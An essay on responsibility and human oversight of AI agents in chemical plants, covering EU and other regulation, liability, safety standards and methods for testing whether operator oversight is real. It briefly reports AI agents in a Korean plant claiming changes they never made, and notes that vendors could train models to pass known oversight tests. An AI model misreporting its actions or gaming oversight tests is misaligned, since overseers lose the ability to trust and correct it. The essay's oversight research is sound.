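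The argument depends on how precisely a person must foresee an error to be responsible for it. Nobody could foresee that the column's agent would misread the log on a particular night. But anyone who installs a language model knows that it will sometimes be wrong, and can be at fault for setting it up so that its errors can move a valve.

A gap can also arise without any learning machine. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out, large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no individual was clearly to blame. AI adds contributors and makes their contributions harder to see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

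- Culpability: nobody can fairly be blamed, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- Moral accountability: people cannot explain to each other why they acted as they did. An operator who accepted a proposal may only be able to repeat the agent's sentence.
- Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. A town's water utility, for example, may depend on a contractor that keeps its pump controller secret.
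- Active responsibility: the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Compulsory insurance would compensate a burned technician but would not establish why the accident happened. A complete log might show the cause, but the firm that installed the agent could still believe that someone else was responsible for warning the plant about updates.

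The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller are less worried. They observe that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable care. They would accept AI on similar terms if its makers kept the risk as low as is technically feasible, both in total and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but reply that the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care for AI. For process plants, that question is already partly settled. Engineers have established methods for studying hazards and approving changes to equipment, and a firm that skipped them for an AI agent would have a poor excuse. But they have no comparable practice for a component whose vendor can change its behaviour overnight.

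### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, the public usually finds somebody to blame, and Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is often the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a system she only partly controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

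Elish's industrial example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply failed because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling-water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

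Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic causes, but also concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points to earlier decisions by managers and designers. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and had ordered valve tests that cut corners to save time and money. Designers had left vital information off the screens.

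Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, so her concept corrects their share of the blame rather than clearing them. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their coverage, mostly in American media, which shows that such misplaced blame occurs but not how often.

She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, blame fell on the manufacturer. The cases came to light slowly, after months of inquiries, and the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. An approval screen puts the column's operator in a worse position than those technicians, because it records, with her name and the time, that she saw the proposal and agreed to it.

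Certification can make it more likely that the operator is blamed. Elish describes autopilots that count as working correctly if they give the pilot a specified time to take over. If a crash follows, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed. A vendor's manual that tells plant operators to verify every recommendation has the same effect.

### One accident at the column

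A hypothetical accident shows the difference between what people knew and what they could change. On Monday, the day shift logs that a flange near the top of the column leaks above 1.15 bar. By Friday the log is long, and the agent's updated model does not use the oldest entries. At three in the morning the pressure reaches 1.10 bar. The agent proposes cutting the feed by a tenth and predicts a peak of 1.20 bar, below the trip limit of 1.35 bar. The operator accepts. At 1.18 bar the flange leaks, and hot vapour burns a technician on the platform. The safety instrumented system does not trip because the pressure never reaches 1.35 bar.

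| | Knew | Did not know | Could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The pressure and the proposal | That the flange leaked, or that the agent skipped entries | Rejected the proposal, or read five days of log first |
| Control engineer | That the flange leaked | That the model had changed | Set a temporary alarm at 1.12 bar |
| Manager | That the flange leaked | That the model had changed | Repaired it on Tuesday instead of waiting until the week's target was met |
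| Integrator, which connected the agent to the plant | That the update skipped old entries, from the vendor's release notes | That the flange leaked | Tested the update on a long log, or warned the plant |
| Model vendor | That the update skipped old entries | Anything about this column | Made the software show a warning whenever it skipped text |

Nobody knew both facts that made the proposal dangerous. An investigator who starts at the control-room screen will soon find the operator's click and may stop there.

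The operator had the authority to refuse but lacked the information to see why she should, and reading five days of entries would have taken much of the time she had. Her share of the responsibility is small under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. It would be larger if the screen had shown that the agent had skipped 40 entries.

The manager probably bears the most responsibility. Running for a week with a known leak was dangerous with or without AI, since a tired operator could have missed Monday's entry too. The control engineer relied on a line in a log when she could have set an alarm. The integrator knew that the plant depended on the log and that the new model read only part of it. The vendor at least disclosed the defect, though how much that excuses the vendor depends on whether the disclosure was in the first line of the release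 notes or on page 30.

This accident therefore leaves little gap in culpability, although a firm might claim one because AI was involved. But if the plant assumed that the integrator tested updates, and the integrator assumed that the plant read release notes, there was a gap in active responsibility.

A small change to the story creates a real culpability gap. Suppose the manager scheduled the repair promptly, the engineer set an alarm and kept people off the platform, and the integrator tested the agent well. On one run in ten thousand, the agent misses the entry, the alarm fails at the same time, and vapour drifts further than anyone had reason to expect. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the technician still needs compensation and somebody has to change the design, so the law cannot rely on blame alone.

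### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on two kinds of company: the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

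- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The requirement to understand limitations would cover a model that skips old log entries. Stopping "in a safe state" suits a process plant better than a plain off switch. But the list does not specify how much time the overseer must have or how many systems she may watch at once. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests cannot easily measure effective oversight.

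The AI Act's duty on automation bias is especially limited. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A night operator who knows about automation bias may still be prone to it when they have forty proposals an hour to approve.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out employers' duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Before using it in a workplace, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The requirements for authority and support fit the problems at Yokkaichi and at the column. However, Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their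 own resources, so it sets no minimum crew.

### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

These duties apply to fewer industrial systems than one might expect. An AI system can be high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product listed in Annex I of the Act or because it has a use listed in Annex III.

The product route has two conditions, according to the European Commission's guidance. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger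 them.

The amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers the column's agent, which exists to optimise but can raise the pressure if it chooses a bad set point. Whether its failure "would endanger" anyone may depend on how far a regulator takes the separate safety system into account. The agent is still very likely to fall outside this route, because the plant bought it as control software and not as part of a product that needs outside assessment.

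The use route covers safety components in critical infrastructure. Annex III, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), limits this to critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and does not list chemical plants. *Recital 55* of the Act describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway. Annex III also covers AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance.

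| System | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Feed and steam optimiser on a chemical column | No |
| Pump scheduler that saves electricity at a waterworks | No, unless its failure would endanger people |
| AI that watches water pressure to protect the network | Yes |
| AI that detects people near a machine | Yes, if the machine needs outside assessment |
| AI that rates operators by how they handle proposals | Yes |

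The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), published for comment in May, give examples of what counts as a safety component. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, lists collision detection in machinery and AI that monitors gas in explosive environments as safety components, but not yield forecasting in agriculture. The Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure* also counts AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as a safety component. Adding an approval button does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because human involvement has no effect on classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

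For the column's agent, the AI Act therefore requires little beyond AI literacy, and the amendment weakened that requirement. Firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that staff reach a particular level. The Act allows the firm to give a person working alone on a night shift an agent that she has no independent way to check, although general workplace safety law still applies.

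### The new dates, and what changed for machines

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure and worker management |
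| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in regulated products, and matching requirements for machinery |

A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption helps the maker of a robot guard that stays the same for ten years. A vendor that regularly replaces its language model will lose the exemption sooner, which is reasonable, but the rule also gives vendors a reason to delay improvements.

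The amendment changed which law applies to machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers will find the technical requirements for high-risk AI in the Machinery Regulation, so they should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must set out those requirements in delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

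The amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union lists the parts of the AI Act that the delegated acts must reflect. The list includes Article 14 but not Article 26. Manufacturers will therefore have to make AI-driven machines that people can oversee, but the duty to give the overseer competence, authority and support does not carry over. Employers still have duties under general workplace safety law, but these are less specific about AI. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain under the AI Act itself, so a chemical site may have to apply different rules to the AI in a robot and the AI in a gas detector.

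The Machinery Regulation already had its own rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators what it is about to do and why. An outside body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, though the wording leaves room for dispute over whether this covers a model that no longer learns once installed.

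For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks in a warehouse, the Regulation requires that the remote supervisor get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. This is more concrete than Article 14 because an inspector can check whether the alert arrives.

### Who pays for defective software

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim compensation by proving that a product was defective and caused the damage, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive did not settle whether software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, whether it runs on site or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

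Suppose the burned technician brings a claim over the column's agent, which reached the market after 9 December 2026. The vendor cannot escape liability by showing that the original version read the whole log, because manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the technician has shown that it is likely.

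Under one provision, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. This counters the moral crumple zone, since the vendor owes the injured technician just as much even if the operator clicked "accept". The protection is weaker if the vapour burns the operator herself, because a court can reduce compensation for the injured person's own fault.

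The Directive covers death, injury and certain damage to private property, but not the firm's lost production or damage to equipment used only for business. The firm has to recover those losses from the integrator or vendor under its contract. The EU has no matching law on fault-based liability, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

### Safety standards

Engineers usually meet legal requirements by following standards. In the EU, a product that complies with an officially referenced "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Delays to this and other standards were one reason for the new dates. In August 2026 EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery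 Regulation. Until they are, manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards for the same requirements, once those exist. For now, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology.

Those existing standards mostly keep AI out of safety functions. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. A level 2 function that is seldom needed may fail once in every 100 to 1,000 demands. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction at level 2 and above. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. It allows an ordinary control system to be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and this limit applies however well an optimiser inside that system performs.

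ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot makers and another for the integrators who build complete cells. Its 2025 revision uses the term "collaborative application" rather than the older "collaborative robot", because the same arm can be safe holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife. Speed limits and protective stops work whether a technician or a learned model chose the movement. They protect workers from injury but don't help them judge whether the robot has put the right part in the right bin.

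ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is the main document linking AI and functional safety. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that could affect one indirectly, and AI that cannot affect one because engineers have sufficiently separated it and constrained its behaviour. The column's agent should belong to the last group, but it moves to the indirect group if the operator relies on its display to respond to an alarm. The report offers guidance without setting requirements, and the standards bodies have been developing a more formal specification to follow it.

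### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no general federal law requiring human oversight of industrial AI and instead regulates the hazards of industrial processes. The process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers, with some exceptions, sites that hold more than about 4.5 tonnes of a flammable liquid such as acetone in one place. The standard does not mention AI, but it requires employers to analyse the hazards of the process, including human factors, and to consult employees. Employers must also manage changes to technology and procedures in writing, and inform and train the affected operators before the changed process starts up.

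A model update that alters how an agent reads the log is plausibly a change of this kind. If so, the American employer would have had to tell the operator about it, although the EU's AI Act would not have required anyone to. The EU's Seveso III Directive also requires change management at sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, so the two systems are closer than the AI Act alone suggests. For the column, these older rules matter more than the AI Act, but a firm may not recognise an overnight software update as a change to the plant.

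South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has applied since January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" AI includes uses in energy supply, drinking-water production and nuclear facilities, but not ordinary chemical production. Businesses that develop such AI, or offer products or services that use it, must provide for human management and supervision, among other safeguards. A firm that only runs a purchased system in its own plant may not be covered. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €20,000, compared with €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the EU Act's high-risk duties.

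South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act puts far more pressure on management. Those in charge of a business face at least a year in prison or a heavy fine if a worker dies because they failed to maintain a proper safety system, including adequate staff and budget. This shifts blame from control-room operators to whoever set the size of the crew. But it could also encourage executives to collect paperwork showing they did everything required, such as a signed oversight procedure, because that is easier than adding a second operator.

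### Whether oversight duties shift blame onto workers

Critics fear that a legal duty of oversight mainly gives firms someone to blame. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed instructions. Suppose a vendor's instructions tell the overseer to verify every output, but the system makes forty proposals an hour, more than anyone can verify. After any accident, the firm can show that the overseer broke the instructions.

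Defenders can reply that the duties bind companies rather than the employee on shift. Article 14 addresses the firm that designs the system, and Article 26 addresses the firm that uses it. An employer who appoints an overseer without authority or support breaks the law, regardless of what the overseer does. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work adds that workers' own duties do not affect the principle of the employer's responsibility. Trying to punish the employee may also fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant control is unfair and can be hard to enforce in court.

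For high-risk systems, this is a good answer to the charge that the law itself makes workers liable. It does much less to limit blame inside the firm, where a manager can reprimand an operator or end her contract without proving anything about her authority or ability. It also doesn't cover systems outside this chapter of the law, including most plant optimisers and, on the employer's side, AI in machinery. For those systems, an employer can choose to add an approval step without any of the protections in Article 26.

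The objection therefore supports giving employers more specific duties, not dropping oversight. Until the law imposes these duties, a plant can write some of them into its own contracts and procedures. It could require the integrator to test every model update on the plant's longest logs before the update reaches the control room, and name the engineer who must approve the result. It could also require accident investigators to establish what the operator could have known, and how much time she had, before recording her click as a cause.

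## Tests of whether human oversight is real

After an accident, an investigator can work out what an operator knew when she approved an AI's recommendation, but a firm that wants to know beforehand whether her approval protects anyone has to test it. The cheapest test is a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives sample items for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, such as whether there is a stop button and whether overseers know that they tend to overtrust AI. A firm could pass both items even if its operator accepts every recommendation.

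Instead of using a checklist, researchers can run an experiment and count the errors that overseers catch in a set time. Experiments cost more, and their results may not carry over to another site. The paper suggests using them where a checklist gives unclear results. That is too lenient for a plant, because a checklist can give clear results even when the approval step provides no real oversight.

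### Influence on the outcome

If an operator always accepts the agent's proposals, anyone who has seen the proposals can predict what the plant will do. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a measure of a person's causal responsibility:

responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y* is the automation's output and *Z* is the action that follows. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The formula gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the automation's output is known.

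Suppose the agent recommends cutting the feed half the time and holding it steady the other half, and the operator is equally likely to agree with either. The total uncertainty is 1 bit. If she agrees 98% of the time, the uncertainty left is

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 = 0.14 bits

so she scores 0.14.

| Operator | Agrees with the agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 |
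| Rarely objects | 98% | 0.14 |
| Often objects | 80% | 0.72 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 |

An engineer can calculate the score from a log without interrupting anyone's work, and a score near zero is a warning. But an operator who decides by tossing a coin gets full marks, because the score measures her influence and not the quality of her decisions. A low score also doesn't always indicate a problem. A competent operator who reads the same instruments as a good agent will usually agree with it, so she can score low even if she would have made every decision the same way alone.

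The score also depends on the mix of proposals. If the agent recommends a cut only 10% of the time and she still agrees 98% of the time, her score rises to 0.27, although she is no more careful. A plant should therefore compare scores only between periods with a similar mix. The formula also relies on behaviour staying stable, which is doubtful for an operator who tires during the night. Separate scores for early and late hours, pooled over many shifts, would be more informative.

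Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon whose operator makes the final decision, and found that the human share is often low. They conclude that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop or having meaningful human control are misleading. This is a fair criticism of policies that only require an operator, but it is weaker against tracing, because the formula counts the engineer's work in setting the agent's limits as part of the automation's share.

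### Telling bad proposals from good ones

An override is useful only if the system's proposal was wrong. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. They propose analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect errors from how readily they report them.

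Suppose 100 proposals include 10 bad ones, and the operator rejects 8 of the bad ones and 9 of the good ones. Her hit rate is 8/10 and her false-alarm rate is 9/90. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is

*d*′ = *z*(0.8) − *z*(0.1) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.1

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who rejects 17% of proposals at random has the same override rate, but catches fewer than two of the bad ones on average and has a *d*′ of zero.

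The tendency to accept or reject has its own measure, the criterion:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

This operator's threshold is 0.22, and a positive value means that she leans towards accepting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement miss changes in this threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, explains that an overseer's accuracy can change because she sees errors more clearly or because she has become more suspicious, and that these two causes call for different design remedies.

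The Siemens circuit-board experiment and its companion study of radiologists show the difference. The *d*′ and *c* values are rough because they come from group averages.

| | Wrong AI outputs overruled | Correct AI outputs overruled | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Factory workers, heat map | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
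| Radiologists, heat map | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Heat maps helped the factory workers tell good AI outputs from bad ones, but the radiologists improved little at this and mainly became more willing to accept the AI's outputs.

How willing an operator should be depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold, which in simplified form is

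*β* = (good proposals / bad proposals) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed error)

A reviewer should reject an agent's proposal when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely with a bad proposal as with a good one. Suppose a needless rejection costs €20,000, a missed error costs €1 million and a tenth of the agent's proposals are bad. *β* is then the odds that a proposal is good, 9 to 1, multiplied by the ratio of the two costs, which gives 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. The reviewer should therefore reject even when the evidence moderately favours the proposal. For an agent with only one bad proposal in 200, *β* is about 4, and the reviewer needs real evidence against a proposal before rejecting it. A fixed target for the override rate would therefore be wrong for one of these agents.

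In small samples, *d*′ can be infinite, as it is for an operator who catches all ten bad proposals. Statisticians therefore add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of bad proposals, and adjust the false-alarm rate in the same way. This correction lowers the score of 2.1 to 2.0. The measure also treats all errors alike, so missing a wasteful proposal counts as much as missing one that could burst a vessel.

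The main difficulty in a plant is knowing which of the agent's proposals were bad. When the operator rejects a proposed feed cut, nobody finds out what it would have done. Engineers can simulate the cut, but the simulator may have the same errors as the agent.

### Planted faults

A seeded-fault test avoids that difficulty because the engineer knows which fault she planted. She might insert a proposal that names the wrong condenser as the source of a problem, then record whether the operator rejects it. Oversight is not real if operators accept planted faults about as often as genuine proposals.

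The number of faults determines how much a good result proves. If an operator missed 5% of faults, she would catch 59 in a row with probability

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

so a perfect result on 59 faults supports a miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. But "no misses in 59" is a harsh pass mark. An operator who misses only 2% would fail it about 70% of the time. A longer test is fairer, since up to four misses in 181 support the same claim and she would pass about 70% of the time.

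Airports have far more experience with such tests than industry does. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real bags and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these false threats, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The machines inserted one into the images of about 3% of bags, and officers learned at once whether they had found it.

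The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through with real prohibited items. Officers with higher scores on the projected false threats were more likely to find these items, and a rise of one standard deviation in score increased the odds of passing a covert test by almost half. Officers found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected threats, so a plant whose staff catch 95% of planted faults should not assume that they catch 95% of real ones.

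Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the individual, and reaching that took an average of 214 false threats per officer. If 3% of proposals are planted, a plant operator who sees ten proposals a shift for 200 shifts a year gets only 60 planted ones. The plant can use such numbers to judge its oversight as a whole, but they are not a good basis for ranking or punishing individuals.

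Scores at the airport rose over the years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become better or had learned to recognise the images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of the images and judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An operator could similarly learn to recognise planted proposals if they arrive exactly on the hour or lack the agent's usual phrasing.

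Planted faults can also be realistic but unrepresentative. An engineer can easily plant a wrong number, but the column's accident began with a missing log entry. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. These reviewers were not people, but a plant should still include in its tests proposals that are wrong because of something they leave out.

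The airport data contained no usable false-alarm rate, so an officer who stopped every bag would have scored 100%. A plant can avoid this by mixing in proposals that engineers have verified as good. It must also keep planted proposals from reaching a valve, so the software should intercept any that the operator accepts and tell her afterwards that they were tests.

### Stop drills and manual running

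Catching a bad proposal helps only if the operator can act on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends using exercises to time how long people take to halt a system, and regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided.

In a control-room test, the trainer should not tell the operator that the agent has failed, since noticing is part of the task. The simulated pressure starts to rise while the agent reports normal operation. The trainer records when the operator notices, when she withdraws the agent, when the fallback takes over and when the pressure stops rising. The time from the first sign of trouble until the pressure stops rising must fit within the process safety time remaining when that sign appears.

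Oversight is not real if the operator has to phone for permission, as operators at Yokkaichi did, or cannot find the command that withdraws the agent. It is also inadequate if she can withdraw the agent in ten seconds but nobody on the shift can start the spare pump. A manual-running drill tests for this second problem. The crew runs the column for an hour or two without the agent, and the trainer compares the result with records from before the plant used the agent.

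An average time can hide a crew that is too slow. If five crews take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 28 minutes, the average is 14, but one crew would be too late if only 20 minutes were available. Drills also make a plant look better prepared than it is if managers hold them on quiet weekday mornings, warn the crews or repeat the same fault until everyone knows the answer. At least some drills should take place at night, on a fault that the crew has not rehearsed.

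### Tracing audits

In a tracing audit, an auditor picks past actions at random and tries to identify the people responsible for each. For a change of feed, for example, she finds out who accepted it, which model version proposed it, who approved that version and who set the limits. She then asks at least one of these people to explain the action and show how they could have changed it.

The audit fails if the trail ends at a shared login, a former employee or a vendor who will not answer, or if the named person can only repeat the agent's output. The auditor should start from the control system's record of valve positions and set points, because the agents in the Korean air-handling plant reported changes they had never made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases in which a person agreed with the AI, which would include the routine approvals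 that accident investigations never examine.

A confident speaker can pass by making up an explanation on the spot. Hindsight also makes almost any bad result look foreseeable, so the auditor should hear the explanation before anyone reveals the outcome. Sample size matters too, because even if the auditor hears good explanations for all twenty sampled actions, about one in seven of all actions could still be untraceable.

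Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two measures for a single past decision. One estimates how much of the information behind it came from the person:

share = *D*(final, system) / [*D*(final, system) + *D*(final, own)]

*D* is a distance between probability estimates. "Final" is the estimate a rational person would reach from all the evidence, "system" is the estimate from the machine's information alone, and "own" is the estimate from the person's information alone.

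Suppose the agent's information raises the chance of a fouled condenser from even odds to 90%. If the operator has no evidence of her own, her final estimate is also 90% and her share is zero. If an independent thermometer shows warm cooling water, which alone would put the chance of fouling at 20%, her combined estimate is 69% and her share is about a third. A plant can use this measure to estimate how much an extra instrument contributes to human control.

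The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It is *e*ᵁ for the chosen action divided by *e*ᵁ for the best one, where *U* is the expected benefit. An operator who made the best choice on the evidence she had scores 1 even if somebody was hurt. This is the right principle for an audit, but the score depends on the units used for *U*. If the expected benefit of the chosen action is 0.5 lower than that of the best one, the action scores 0.61. In units a tenth the size, the same action scores 0.007. An auditor would therefore have to fix the scale before looking at any case.

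*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compares the action taken with an alternative and attributes blame according to what each party knew. In the flange accident, the control engineer knew about the leak and could have set an alarm in minutes. Suppose she could have expected the alarm to cut the chance of an injury from 10% to 2%. The operator did not know about the leak, so had no reason to think rejecting the proposal would make anyone safer. On these figures, far more of the blame goes to the engineer.

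### Changing a priority

A tracking test changes something that people want and checks whether the plant's behaviour follows. For example, engineers run two versions of the same simulated night. In the second version, the downstream unit will shut down if its feed falls at all. The engineers run each version 20 times because a language model's answers vary. If the agent proposes cutting the feed in 18 runs of the first version and 17 of the second, it is ignoring the new priority. The plant as a whole may still pass if the operator knows about the downstream unit and rejects the cut, so the engineers need to record the final action as well as the proposal.

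Rewording the shift log without changing its meaning should not change the agent's proposal. If it reverses the proposal in eight runs out of 20, the agent is responding to phrasing. The test also needs an instruction that the system should resist, such as a request for more feed while the pressure is close to its limit. A system that obeyed every request would track people's motives, but not the normative reasons that Veluwenkamp thinks matter.

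The result depends on where engineers put the new information. An agent may respond well to a priority typed into its prompt but miss the same fact in a five-day-old log entry, where a real plant would have it. If a learned controller has no input for the new priority, engineers can usefully measure the delay between a person's decision and the controller's first changed action. A three-week delay may be acceptable when the steam price changes, but not when a flange is leaking.

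A good result applies only to the priorities someone thought to change. If the vendor learns the scenarios, it can train the next model to pass them, so the plant should keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

### With and without the overseer

The tests so far measure what an overseer can do, but a firm also wants to know whether oversight makes the plant safer. EDPS (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

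The direct test is to run the same simulated faults with the agent alone, the operator alone and the two together. If the pair does no better than the agent alone, the approval step has added nothing on those faults and may have made things worse. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people advised by an AI more accurate than they are do better if they lean towards accepting its advice. A manager who responds to a poor result by demanding more overrides could therefore lower the plant's performance.

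The comparison should include other ways of using the same people. *Beyond AI advice* examines one in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time and each operator 90%, with independent errors. The arrangement is right in

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 98.1%

of cases, better than either alone. Operators trained at the same plant will share some blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller, and a night shift with one operator has no second person to ask.

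Real accidents are too rare to compare how a plant performs with and without an overseer, and even ordinary shutdowns may be too rare. If the column shuts down four times a year without an overseer and twice with one, the plant would need about 12 years of each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It therefore has to rely on simulated faults, which leave out any that nobody thought to simulate. An overseer may also be there so that someone is accountable for the plant, and comparing the number of shutdowns cannot show whether she serves that purpose.

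### A score from automated driving

Calvert describes a cascade model that he and colleagues built to quantify tracing in automated driving. They identify the parts of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and surrounding traffic. They assess how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and combine the results into a score.

A plant could adapt the idea by rating each person from 0 to 5 on understanding, authority and time to act, and using the lowest rating as that person's score. The night operator might get 2, 5 and 1, for a score of 1. The engineer who set the limits might get 4, 4 and 4, but those ratings would hold only until the next vendor update. Managers could use the ratings to decide where to spend money. For example, more training would not raise the operator's score unless she also had more time to act.

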